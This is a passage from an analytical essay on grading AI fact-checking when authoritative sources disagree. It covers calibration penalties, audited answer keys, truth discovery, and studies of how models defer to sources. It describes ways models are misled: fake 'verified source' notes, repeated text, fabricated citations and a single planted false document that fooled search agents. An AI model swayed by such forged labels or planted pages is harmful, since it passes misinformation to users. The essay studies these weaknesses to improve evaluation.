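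Cochrane said in March 2023 that it wanted to reword the review's summary and abstract, but dropped this plan in June 2024. *Cochrane U-turn on masks*, a post on Jefferson's blog Trust the Evidence, complained that the editor-in-chief's statement had undermined the review. In *Update on Cochrane Review of Masks*, Prasad reports that his team looked at other Cochrane reviews with negative conclusions and wide confidence intervals, and found that people had always interpreted them as negative. He concludes that the editor-in-chief acted inappropriately. His finding suggests that Cochrane treated the mask review differently, but it doesn't show which approach was right, because people may have been misreading the other reviews.

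### Disagreements about values

Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist who has studied masks, told FactCheck.org that community masking might cut transmission by 10–20%, which he considers worthwhile. Julii Brainard, an expert on systematic reviews, thinks surgical masks probably help a little, but doubts the value of a measure that many people hate and have to keep up for a long time. More trials could narrow the range of estimates, but people would still have to decide how much discomfort a 10% reduction is worth.

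A fixed tie-break will still score a contested claim if the top source has published a recommendation on it. With the European Commission at the top, "Europe should ban glyphosate" scores false, because the Commission has approved its use until December 2033. The Commission can settle the factual claim that glyphosate is approved in the EU, but whether Europe should ban it depends partly on how cautious a society should be, and the Commission's rank doesn't make its view on that a fact.

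Value judgments can be harder to notice in words like "safe". They also affect how much evidence people demand. Portier and colleagues think public health concern is legitimate once it is credible that a chemical causes cancer, even if chance or bias could still explain the findings. Someone who worries more about losing a useful weedkiller might want stronger proof. An evaluator can partly address this by scoring only the factual component, such as how many cancers to expect at a given dose, and not the recommendation.

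### The penalty for calibrated answers

On contested claims, a well-calibrated model should often give an answer like "60% likely". A common way to grade such answers is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), with lower scores being better.

Suppose the top source's position on some claim is 60% likely to be true. The fixed tie-break records that position as true in the answer key. Under squared-error scoring, a model that assigns it a probability of 60% then receives a penalty of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, while a model that assigns it 100% receives no penalty.

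The result is different if the evaluator scores both models against the truth. The model that assigns 60% gets a loss of 0.16 if the claim is true and 0.36 if it is false, so its expected loss is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The model that assigns 100% gets a loss of 0 if the claim is true and 1 if it is false, so its expected loss is 0.40.

This holds for any probability. If the claim has probability *p* of being true and the model states *q*, its expected loss against the truth is

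*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The model can't affect *p*(1 − *p*), so it does best by giving the real probability, *q* = *p*. When it is scored against the top source instead, its loss is (1 − *q*)², which is smallest when *q* is 1, however doubtful the source's position is.

The size of the problem depends on the source:

| Chance the source is right | Loss against the source, calibrated answer | Loss against the source, answer of 100% | Expected loss against the truth, calibrated answer | Expected loss against the truth, answer of 100% |
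|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

When a source is right 99% of the time, the penalty for giving calibrated answers is too small to matter. The penalty becomes serious on contested claims, where an honest statement of uncertainty is most useful to the person asking.

Developers who train a model on this score reward it for reporting certainty whenever it can reliably predict the top source's position. If it can predict that position with only 70% confidence, its best answer is 70%. The model could then appear perfectly calibrated on the test even though its probabilities estimate the source's position rather than whether the claim is true.

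### Deleting disputed claims

Many test makers avoid these problems by removing claims on which sources disagree, as Haas and colleagues did with some of their questions. This keeps doubtful answers out of the answer key and is sensible for a test of basic factual knowledge, but the test then can't measure how a model behaves when the answer is uncertain.

Deleting the contested claims can change which model looks better. Suppose two models answer 100 claims, of which 80 are settled and 20 are contested. Both give every settled answer with 100% confidence, and model A gets 76 of these right while model B gets 77. On each contested claim, the top source is 60% likely to be right. Model A assigns that source's answer a probability of 60%, and model B assigns it 100%.

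| Scoring method | Total loss, model A | Total loss, model B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the contested claims | 4 | 3 | B |
| Fixed tie-break | 7.2 | 3 | B |
| Truth (expected) | 8.8 | 11 | A |

Deleting the contested claims gives A no credit for its better judgment, and the fixed tie-break penalizes A for it. An evaluator can't calculate the last row while the claims are still contested, but could do so later for any that researchers settle.

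There is some evidence that removing difficult items affects rankings. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested language models that judge whether a document supports a statement. They collected examples from 14 existing benchmarks and first discarded the roughly 42% whose statements a language model classified as ambiguous or unverifiable. Among the 1,749 examples in their final collection, they still found 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%) and 117 with the wrong label (6.7%). When they removed the ambiguous examples and corrected the labels, MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, fell from second place to fifth out of nine.

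Most of these ambiguities came from the text, such as a missing name or a vague phrase, and not from conflicts between authorities. Seo and colleagues changed labels and removed examples at the same time, so the new ranking doesn't isolate the effect of deletion. Deciding what to delete was also hard, since pairs of annotators initially agreed only 52.4% of the time on the 344 examples inspected by hand.

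Dropping contested claims also gives influence to anyone who can create a disagreement. Suppose an evaluator drops every claim on which major health agencies disagree. When the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism, this evaluator would have had to drop the claim that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism.

### Labelling claims "inconclusive"

An evaluation could also keep disputed claims and give them the reference answer "inconclusive", so that a model gets credit for saying the evidence doesn't settle the matter. For a claim like "wearing a mask lowers a person's risk of infection", this would be fairer than choosing one sentence from the Cochrane abstract.

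The label covers very different situations, though. Cochrane's reviewers found no randomised trials of face shields and 12 of medical masks, but an evaluator might call the evidence on both inconclusive. If a single respected agency dissents, a claim that is 95% likely to be true could get the same label as one that is 50% likely. The answer "experts disagree" would then get full marks on both claims, even though it would give the user almost no help with the 95% claim.

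Some benchmarks don't even distinguish missing evidence from contrary evidence. Seo and colleagues used several datasets with three labels, for documents that support a statement, contradict it or do neither. They merged the last two labels into "not attributable" so that they could score all their datasets the same way. This is reasonable for testing whether a document supports a claim, but a reader who used the merged label to judge whether the claim is true couldn't tell a claim that the document contradicts from one that it doesn't mention.

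The evaluator also needs a rule for how much disagreement makes a claim inconclusive. If one dissenting expert is enough, very few claims about health will have an answer. If only major agencies count, the evaluator has to decide which agencies are major, which means ranking sources again.

### The case for ending disputes by rule

A defender of the fixed tie-break can reply that every method eventually has to settle on an answer. A committee that weighs the evidence on glyphosate still has to write something in the answer key, and its members may never agree. If a test leaves every difficult claim open, developers can't learn much from it about how their models handle such claims.

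Defenders can also point out that false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one, is an error. The summary of PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) mentions at least one group of researchers that thinks glyphosate likely causes cancer and others that consider it safe when people follow the instructions. That is accurate, but it doesn't show how many researchers hold each view. In the EU's 2015 review, all the national experts but one agreed that the evidence didn't show that glyphosate causes cancer. A joint WHO and FAO meeting concluded in 2016 that a cancer risk from diet was unlikely, as Tarazona and colleagues report. These bodies weren't fully independent of each other, because they read many of the same company studies, but "scientists are divided" would still understate the support for their view.

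Under the Brier score, false balance is worse than deference when the top source is more than 75% likely to be right. A model that answers 50% to everything loses 0.25 on every claim, while a model that always repeats the top source with complete certainty has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance that the source is right. In the earlier example with four sources, the best source was right on 84% of the claims on which they disagreed, so repeating it would lose 0.16 on average. Giving its answer a probability of 84% would lose about 0.13, less than either of the other approaches.

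This is a good argument against treating every dispute as evenly balanced. It supports the fixed tie-break only if the evaluator must treat each claim as either certain or evenly balanced, and knows that the top source is above the 75% line on the claims in question, which a ranking doesn't show. I would guess that EFSA is above the line on whether glyphosate in food causes cancer. For the claim that masks make no difference, the editor-in-chief of the top source has said that its review was inconclusive, so an evaluator has little reason to mark that claim true in the key.

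## Do language models already defer to authority?

When sources disagree, a fixed hierarchy rewards a model for agreeing with the highest-ranked one. Training models on such scores could make the problem worse if they already give authoritative sources too much credit, but it might help if they give reliable sources too little. Several experiments from 2026 measured how much credit models give to sources by changing the stated source of a claim and recording how a model's answer changed.

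### An order of preference that repetition can reverse

When a model agrees with a real newspaper, it may be deferring to the newspaper or may have already learned the fact in training. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) avoided this problem by inventing both the facts and the sources. They wrote 7,440 pairs of descriptions of fictional people, buildings, events and so on, changing one detail within each pair, such as a person's nationality. They then asked 13 open-weight models which detail was correct.

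Each model saw a pair once without sources and once with them. For example, one description might come from a government registry and the other from a social media user. If *A* is the detail from the registry, the model's preference for the registry is

P(*A*, sources shown) − P(*A*, sources hidden),

where P is the probability the model gives to *A*. A model that goes from 50% to 70% has a preference of 20 points. Schuster and colleagues averaged this over all the pairs and showed each pair in both orders, because models often favour an option for its position.

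The models ranked sources in much the same order: government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The order barely changed when the models were allowed to call the question unanswerable, though most of them usually chose an answer anyway.

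The models didn't apply this apparent source hierarchy strictly. When two social media users gave the same description in separate tables, the models moved towards it by 33.9 points on average and preferred it to the government's. They were mostly responding to the repeated text rather than to the agreement between two users, which might have been a reasonable ground for the shift. When both users' names appeared above a single table, the shift was only 6.2 points, but when one user's table appeared twice, it was 30.0. Both a fixed tie-break and a careful person weighing the evidence would ignore the second copy.

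Schuster and colleagues reduced this weakness in one small model, Gemma-3-4B, by training it to give the same probabilities whether or not a table was repeated and adding a prompt about credibility. When a government source conflicted with an unattributed table, the effect of repetition fell by 79%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The preference for the government source fell by only about 27%, from 29.6 points to 21.5.

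The facts are fictional, so neither answer is correct and the experiment can't show whether the models' preferences make them more accurate. Schuster and colleagues don't recommend the order they found, and write that no hierarchy is perfect for every context.

### Notes from a "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions with known answers, first without a source and then with a note that began "According to the verified source, the answer is" and gave a wrong answer. In seven of the eight models, the note flipped between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 0.6% of them, although the researchers could score only about 77% of its responses.

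They also had the user claim expertise by saying "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is", followed by the same wrong answer. The table gives the results for five of the models. The last two columns show the percentage-point change in the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Correct answers flipped by the source | Change with the source | Change with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 87.5% | +79.6 | +0.8 |
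| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma 4 | 62.9% | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The gap was smaller in the other three models. The user had about 85% as much effect as the source on Qwen3.5, about 75% as much on OLMo-3.1, and a similar effect on OLMo-2.

Developers train models to resist sycophancy, which is agreeing with users because of what they assert. Kumar and Chopra's results suggest that a model can resist users fairly well and still give in to a source. Part of the difference may come from wording, since "pretty sure" is weaker than "verified". In a separate test, changing a note's wording from hedged to most authoritative raised Gemma 4's wrong answers from about 13% to 67%.

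### Two kinds of deference inside the models

Kumar and Chopra also looked for the difference inside the open-weight models. As a model processes text, it produces lists of numbers called activations. They found a pattern associated with a source's endorsement by averaging the activations for prompts with a wrong note from a source and subtracting the average for prompts with no note. They found a pattern for users the same way, then cancelled one pattern at a time while the model answered.

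If a single mechanism produced both kinds of deference, cancelling either pattern should reduce both about equally. The changes below are again in percentage points:

| Model | Pattern cancelled | Change in following a wrong source | Change in following a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
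| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, cancelling the source pattern mainly affected deference to sources, and cancelling the user pattern mainly affected agreement with users. The two effects were only partly separate in OLMo-3.1, where cancelling the source pattern reduced agreement with users as much as cancelling the user pattern did.

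The two patterns are nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.99 (1 would mean they point in the same direction). Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each pattern represents the fact that someone endorsed an answer, and that a small remainder depends on who endorsed it. To test this remainder, they left the prompt unchanged and shifted the activations from "source" towards "user", which closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two kinds of deference in the same three models.

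The results for the other two open-weight models were inconclusive. In OLMo-2, cancelling a pattern linked to the model's general role as an assistant reduced source deference just as much, and in Gemma 4 no pattern worked reliably. Still, the evidence from three models makes it worthwhile to test source deference separately, because a developer who measures only sycophancy could miss a large weakness.

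### When a flipped answer comes from a good policy

Deferring to a source can make a model more accurate overall, even if it flips some right answers to wrong ones. Suppose a model is right on 75% of questions with two possible answers, and a source is right on 90%, independently of the model. If the model can't tell which of its own answers are doubtful, Raz's argument applies and it does best to defer every time. It then corrects its own mistake on 22.5% of questions and gives up a right answer on 7.5%, which raises its accuracy from 75% to 90%. Its flip rate on Kumar and Chopra's measure would still be 100%.

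If the source is right only 60% of the time, the flip rate is still 100%, but accuracy falls to 60%. Whether a flip rate is evidence of bias therefore depends on how reliable the source is. Kumar and Chopra agree that a fuller test should also measure how well models use correct information from sources.

The reliability of an unnamed "verified source" is unknown, and anyone who can give a model text can use that label. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 answered more than 90% of the questions correctly without a note, so the source would need to be very reliable to deserve so much deference. I think these two models were probably too trusting, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

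In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, and added a line such as "A [persona] thinks the answer is [X]". The suggested answer was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The persona had one of four levels of expertise, which in medicine ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. Personas with more expertise generally had more influence on the models, including those trained to reason step by step.

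A small version of DeepSeek-R1, for example, answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly on its own. A chief resident's endorsement raised its accuracy by 11.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 9.3 when it was wrong. For a board-certified physician, the changes were +38.1 and −35.6. If the physician is right with probability *r*, the expected change is

38.1*r* − 35.6(1 − *r*),

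which is positive when *r* is above about 48%. Real physicians would probably beat that on medical exam questions, so this much deference would help the model on average. One cost is that the model also became more confident in its answers when the physician was wrong, which makes these errors harder for a user to notice.

The results don't all follow this pattern. Some models scored close to chance without an endorsement, and Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy in mathematics rose from 29.5% to 48% when a high school student endorsed a *wrong* answer. The extra line must have affected some models in ways unrelated to expertise. The models were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters.

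### Citations on true and false claims

An experiment that attaches sources only to false claims has a limitation similar to that of the flip rate. A model that rejected every claim would get a perfect score, while one that sensibly trusted good sources would look gullible. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) paired both true and false claims with both real and fabricated citations, in 220,564 prompts covering general knowledge, science, law and medicine.

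This design can help separate warranted trust from bias because the two predict different results. If a model is biased toward citations, adding any citation, even a fabricated one, should make it accept more claims, both true and false. If its trust is warranted, only real citations that support the claim should increase acceptance. If it is biased against citations, adding one should make it reject more claims, both true and false.

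The researchers measured how often seven models gave an answer that an AI judge marked as a hallucination:

| Model | True claims: change in errors with a fabricated citation | False claims: effect of citations on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +22.3 points | Fewer |
| GPT 5.4 mini | +19.6 points | Fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.0 points | Fewer |
| Gemma 4 31B | +10.2 points | More |
| Phi-4 Mini | +3.8 points | More |
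| Gemma 3 4B | +3.7 points | More |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +3.2 points | Little change |

Khurana and colleagues attribute the errors on true claims to authority pressure, but a model that simply deferred to citations would be more likely to accept a true claim that carried one. The first three models made more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones, which suggests that a citation made them more likely to reject any claim. The next three made more errors on both, so the citations seem mostly to have made them worse at telling true claims from false ones. The prestige of the journal in the fabricated citation made no consistent difference.

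Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points. But many of these citations didn't support the claim, so the increase doesn't establish that the models were reacting to citations as such. Half of all citations came from a different field, and for general knowledge claims the researchers used publication details from the other subjects. A model has reason to doubt a legal claim that cites a medical paper, even a real one. The experiment therefore separates true claims from false ones better than it separates good citations from bad ones.

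The judge may have added to the errors by marking answers as hallucinations when a model accepted a true claim but repeated its fabricated citation. The researchers also ran four of the models on only 15,000 of the prompts.

### False claims in the name of the WHO

The experiments so far usually used a fictional or unnamed endorser, but Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, included the World Health Organization (WHO). They asked four models to rate their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Four of the claims were clearly false, such as that childhood vaccines cause autism. Each model then wrote a statement contradicting its own view, and the researchers presented it as coming from one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the WHO. They also varied the evidence, from a pilot study of 24 people to a replicated randomised trial of 8,200, and asked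 the model to rate the claim again.

Qi and Lerman's main measure divides the change in a model's rating by the source's level times the level of the evidence, each from 1 to 4. It averaged between 0.02 and 0.26 on the clearly false claims, and they describe the models as immune. But the division makes large changes look small. A model whose rating moves two points after the WHO cites a large trial scores only 2/16, or 0.125. The appendix reports that claims attributed to the WHO changed all four models' ratings by one to two points on average. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, this is hard to reconcile with other figures in the paper, which show almost no movement on three of the four false claims.

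A model that began at "strongly disagree" would still somewhat disagree after a two-point move, so the WHO's name made the models less sure but didn't reverse their view. Becoming less sure would be reasonable if the WHO really had announced such a trial. Any bias would lie in believing that it had, since a model that knows the WHO's position on vaccines and autism has good reason to doubt it.

### Do models trust the publishers that deserve it?

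Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, compared how much models trusted 132 real news sites with the sites' reliability, as scored by earlier researchers. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that one of the sites had given a particular number, and asked again. They ran nearly 670,000 trials.

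A site's reliability hardly affected how far the models moved their answers. Its popularity had about twice the effect, which was still weak. Newer and larger models were better at resisting numbers that would have taken them further from the truth, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025, so current models may do better. The reliability scores also rate whole sites, and *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes that a source's credibility can depend on the claim.

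Together with the earlier experiments, this suggests that models respond strongly to words like "verified" and "physician" but weakly to real differences between named publishers. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and questions. If the pattern holds, the models' main fault is that they respond to a source's label more than to its record, rather than that they trust authority in general.

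### Would training on hierarchy-based scores make this worse?

Nobody seems to have trained a model on scores from a fixed tie-break and then measured its deference, so any answer is partly inference. The closest experiment is by Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*. They gave models a claim and several pieces of evidence, each labeled as coming from a high-trust or low-trust source. They then swapped the high and low labels and left the evidence unchanged. In their view, labels should affect a model's confidence but not its verdict. In Qwen3 models, the swap changed 4% to 23% of confident verdicts.

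They next trained two Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts, relevant citations and the right format, regardless of trust labels. Training still made the 8-billion-parameter model's verdicts *more* sensitive to the labels in all six settings. In the main setting, the share of verdicts that changed rose from 10.5% to 15.0%. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the effect was small and inconsistent in direction.

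A likely reason is that every training claim with a low-trust source was false, so the label helped to predict the verdict. But switches to or from "not enough information" accounted for the entire increase, rising from 6.3% to 12.5%. Reversals between "supported" and "refuted" fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. Someone who thinks a model should withhold a verdict when its sources are poor might see part of this change as an improvement.

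With a fixed tie-break, the link between label and reward would be much tighter, because the top source's answer *is* the reference answer. In the earlier example with four independent sources, one was right 90% of the time and the others 75%. Suppose we train a model on claims on which these sources disagree:

| What the model does | Agreement with the answer key | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the top source | 100% | 84% |
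| Weighs all four sources correctly | 91% | 89% |

Training would reward copying more, even though copying is less accurate. Copying is also easier to learn, since the model only has to find the right name in its search results. I therefore expect this kind of training to strengthen deference to the label, and some of the effect to carry over to new sources with similar labels. The model would then be easier to mislead by forging a label or by changing what the top source says, as happened with the CDC's page on autism.

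The effect may be smaller, for three reasons. If sources agree on most of the training claims, a model usually earns the same reward by reading the evidence as by reading the label. If the model answers from memory without seeing any sources, it may learn the top source's positions without learning to follow labels. And a ranking based on measured accuracy might correct existing faults in models, such as being swayed by repetition or by a site's popularity. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) raises this hopeful possibility in its title.

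Su and colleagues also tried to reduce the models' sensitivity to labels by training on each claim twice, once with the labels swapped, and rewarding the same correct verdict both times. This reduced the smaller model's sensitivity by 7% to 35% in four of the six settings, without loss of accuracy, but had no detectable effect on the larger model. The method is hard to combine with a fixed tie-break, because swapping the ranks of two sources that disagree can then change the "correct" verdict.

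## What could replace a fixed ranking?

An evaluator who gives up a fixed ranking still needs an answer key. The smallest change is to keep a ranking but adjust it according to the evidence, as GRADE does. Other proposals start without a ranking of sources, but each relies on somebody's authority at a later step.

### Letting models challenge the answer key

Test makers usually publish an answer key once and then leave it alone. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, propose a procedure called Audit-then-Score, which lets the models that take a test contest its key. They apply it to long research reports by AI agents, where checking a single sentence can take hours. Each claim in the key has a label (supported, inconclusive or contradictory) and a written rationale. The procedure has six steps:

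1. Specialists label the claims, which produces the first version of the key.
2. A model, called the challenger, labels the same claims.
3. Wherever it disagrees with the key, the challenger submits its own label and evidence.
4. An auditor, who may be a specialist or another AI agent, compares the two rationales and accepts the challenge only if its evidence is stronger.
5. The accepted changes go into a new version of the key.
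6. The researchers score the challenger against the new version.

To measure how well specialists do alone, Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level researchers and had AI systems write reports on questions from their fields. Each specialist checked the three reports they felt most confident about. The team had hidden claims with known answers among the claims to be checked. Some were real sentences from a report with an error inserted, such as reversing cause and effect. The others were narrow claims that a cited source clearly supported.

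Working alone, the specialists correctly labelled only 60.8% of the 143 known-answer claims. Of these claims, 120 contained an inserted error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The specialists must have accepted at least 33 false claims.

They then audited three AI agents in turn, each stronger than the last. Their accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first audit, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third. The reported percentages for the first audit work out to these counts:

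| Specialist at first | Agent | Specialist right after the audit | Specialist wrong after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 19 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 16 |

Before the audit, the specialists were right on 87 claims and the agent on 104. After it, the specialists were right on 115. They accepted most of the agent's good challenges and rejected most of the bad ones. But they corrected none of the 16 claims that both had got wrong, because a claim is audited only when the agent disagrees with the specialists' answer.

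The same gap affects another of the paper's results. Huang and colleagues re-examined cases where their fact-checking agent disagreed with older answer keys. The agent's estimated accuracy then rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on one benchmark and from 82.0% to 93.0% on another. The older keys probably do contain many errors, but this check could only raise the agent's score, because it left out claims where the agent and the key agreed.

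### Who audits the auditor?

The known-answer claims in this procedure serve as a check on the auditor, because accuracy on them should fall if the auditor starts accepting bad challenges. But these claims contain either planted errors or narrow facts, and nobody can write one about a contested question such as whether glyphosate causes cancer. The 90.9% is therefore weak evidence of how well auditors would handle contested claims.

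Huang and colleagues plan to give most future audits to AI agents. In their tests, an agent that audited another agent's labels produced a more accurate key than the first agent had produced alone. They worry that the key could drift towards the habits of its challengers and auditors, so specialists will recheck it whenever changes have affected more than 5% of the labels.

AI challengers and auditors can also fall for the same false document. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested agents on 100 questions they could answer by combining ordinary business records, then added one plausible document that stated a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points in the four models that had done well without the false document. GPT-5.4, for example, fell from 81.7% to 15.7%. The agents often found the true records and followed the false document anyway. Newer models may be harder to fool, but if the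 challenger and the auditor search the same web, one planted page could persuade both.

Using specialists also takes a lot of time. Building the key for 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert work, or about 25 minutes a claim. The first round of labelling took about two-thirds of the effort on the test set, and any key made by experts would need that round. The three audits took 21%, 8% and 6%, falling because there were fewer disagreements each time.

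A procedure like this might have helped with the old peanut advice, since a challenger could have pointed out that the advice came without evidence. But a paediatrician auditing the key might not have accepted that challenge against the profession's own academy.

### Learning which sources to trust

The log-odds weights in the earlier arithmetic require the evaluator to know how accurate each source is. Computer scientists have developed methods, called truth discovery, that estimate the sources' accuracy and the true answers together. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes the principle these methods share. A source gets a high weight if it often gives true answers, and an answer counts as true if sources with high weights support it. This is circular, but an algorithm can start with equal weights, then alternate between estimating the answers and updating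 the weights until the results stop changing.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, use a version of this for language models that look up documents before answering:

1. Give each of the *N* sources a weight of 1.
2. For each question, choose the answer with the largest total weight behind it.
3. For each source, calculate *w*, the share of its answers that match the chosen ones, and set its new weight to *Nw* − 1.
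4. Repeat the second and third steps.

*Integrating Conflicting Data*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, has an example we can try these steps on. It lists where five computer scientists worked, according to different sources. Source A is right about all five.

| Scientist | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin |
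| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington |

With equal weights, the first vote gives the right employer for four scientists and a three-way tie for Carey. Source A matches the vote on all four of those scientists, B on three and C on two. Their new weights are 3 × 1 − 1 = 2, 3 × 0.75 − 1 = 1.25 and 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. In the second vote, UC Irvine wins for Carey with 2 against 1.25 and 0.5. The algorithm now has all five employers right, without any prior information about which source was best.

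Now add sources D and E, which copied from C. D matches C exactly, while E differs only in giving a wrong employer for Stonebraker. The first vote is now wrong about DeWitt, Carey and Halevy, and the weights come out like this:

| Source | Matches with the first vote | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| B | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| C | 5 of 5 | 4 |
| D | 5 of 5 | 4 |
| E | 4 of 5 | 3 |

In the second vote, the wrong answer for DeWitt wins 11 to 1, and further rounds don't change the result. The only source that is right about all five people has a quarter of the weight of a source that is wrong about three of them.

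Dong and colleagues detect copying by looking for shared mistakes. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so independent sources often agree on the true answer but seldom on the same false one. Suppose sources are wrong 20% of the time, each question has 100 possible false answers, and a copier copies 80% of its data. Under their formula, each shared false answer multiplies the odds that one source copied from the other by about 400, while each shared true answer multiplies them by only 1.2.

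The algorithm has to estimate which answers are false as it goes. On the five-source table, its first estimates of accuracy were 52% for A and 53% for C. By the fourth round it identified every employer correctly, and by the eleventh its estimates were 97% for A and 40% for C.

They also tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookshops, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple vote got 71% of the lists right, learned weights got 79%, and learned weights with copy detection got 87%. In simulations where 80% of the sources were copiers, learned weights without copy detection did worse than a simple vote.

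Copy detection stops crude manipulation but not careful manipulation. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, even 1,000 falsifiers that copied all their data from one another couldn't establish a single false answer. But four falsifiers were enough when they gave mostly accurate data on everything else and varied it a little. An official source could cause a similar problem unintentionally. If the CDC has thousands of accurate pages and one bad page about autism, an algorithm that gives the CDC a single weight will barely lower that weight. Separate weights for each subject would help, but the algorithm would have fewer answers from which to estimate each weight.

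Chance also matters when there is little data. The survey by Li, Gao and colleagues includes a table in which three sources give the birthplaces of six politicians, and all three disagree about Gandhi. If the steps above break that tie in favour of Porbandar, the right answer, they give all six birthplaces correctly. Choosing Mumbai instead makes the third source dominant, and the algorithm gets three birthplaces wrong, including Barack Obama's, which it gives as Kenya. Two evaluators with identical data could therefore get different answer keys unless they agree on how to break ties.

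Researchers usually still rely on authoritative sources when they test these methods, because they need to know the right answers. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) compared many such methods on data about share prices and flights. The methods were right 96% of the time on average, though none was consistently the best. For share prices, the researchers took the right answers from a vote of five well-known financial websites, so the score partly measures agreement with well-known websites. For flights, they used the airlines' own sites, which is more convincing because airlines are well placed to know when their planes left.

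### Scoring what a source said

Another option is attribution, as in the earlier example of the survey's figure for Mount Ostrel. The evaluator scores "agency X says Y" instead of Y, and needs only a dated copy of the agency's publication to check the answer.

An evaluator could check only whether a chatbot attributes claims correctly, but people usually want to know whether the claims are true. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. The chatbot answers that the CDC says studies have not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism, and that the American Academy of Pediatrics says studies show no link. Both attributions are correct, so the answer gets full marks, but the parent still doesn't know whether to worry. A chatbot that quoted only the CDC would also get full marks. The evaluator could require it to quote every major source, but would then need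 a list of major sources.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution as a first step towards an answer. It outlines an AI system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true, with no stake in the effects of its predictions. Before training, a program would record direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts. It would record nearly everything else as communication acts, meaning that a particular source made a claim at a particular time.

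One of their examples is a claim by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The training data would record as fact only that the society said this. The system would treat the truth of the claim as a separate unknown and estimate its probability from all the other records. It would presumably find the claim very unlikely, because the claim is consistent with so few of them.

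This separation allows the system to consider why a source made a statement. A statement multiplies the odds in favour of a claim by

P(source says it | claim is true) / P(source says it | claim is false).

If the health secretary would have ordered the CDC's new page regardless of what the studies showed, the two probabilities are equal and the ratio is 1, so reading the page should not change the odds.

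So far this is a design supported by mathematical arguments. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the program that sorts the records, but no finished algorithm. They also assume that the system will learn to explain what people say mainly by estimating what is true, and they accept that this still needs testing. Authority still matters in two ways. Each record includes its source so that the system can give reliable sources more weight, and the designers have to decide which statements to enter as facts.

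An evaluator could use the same separation now by asking a chatbot what the main sources say and how likely the claim is to be true. The account of the sources is easy to score, but scoring the likelihood still requires a reference answer, so attribution solves only part of the problem.

### Notes that opposing sides find helpful

On the social network X, volunteers can write notes that correct misleading posts. A note becomes public only after enough contributors with different viewpoints rate it as helpful, so one political camp can't easily publish notes by outvoting the other. *COMMUNITYFACT* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) turned these notes into an answer key.

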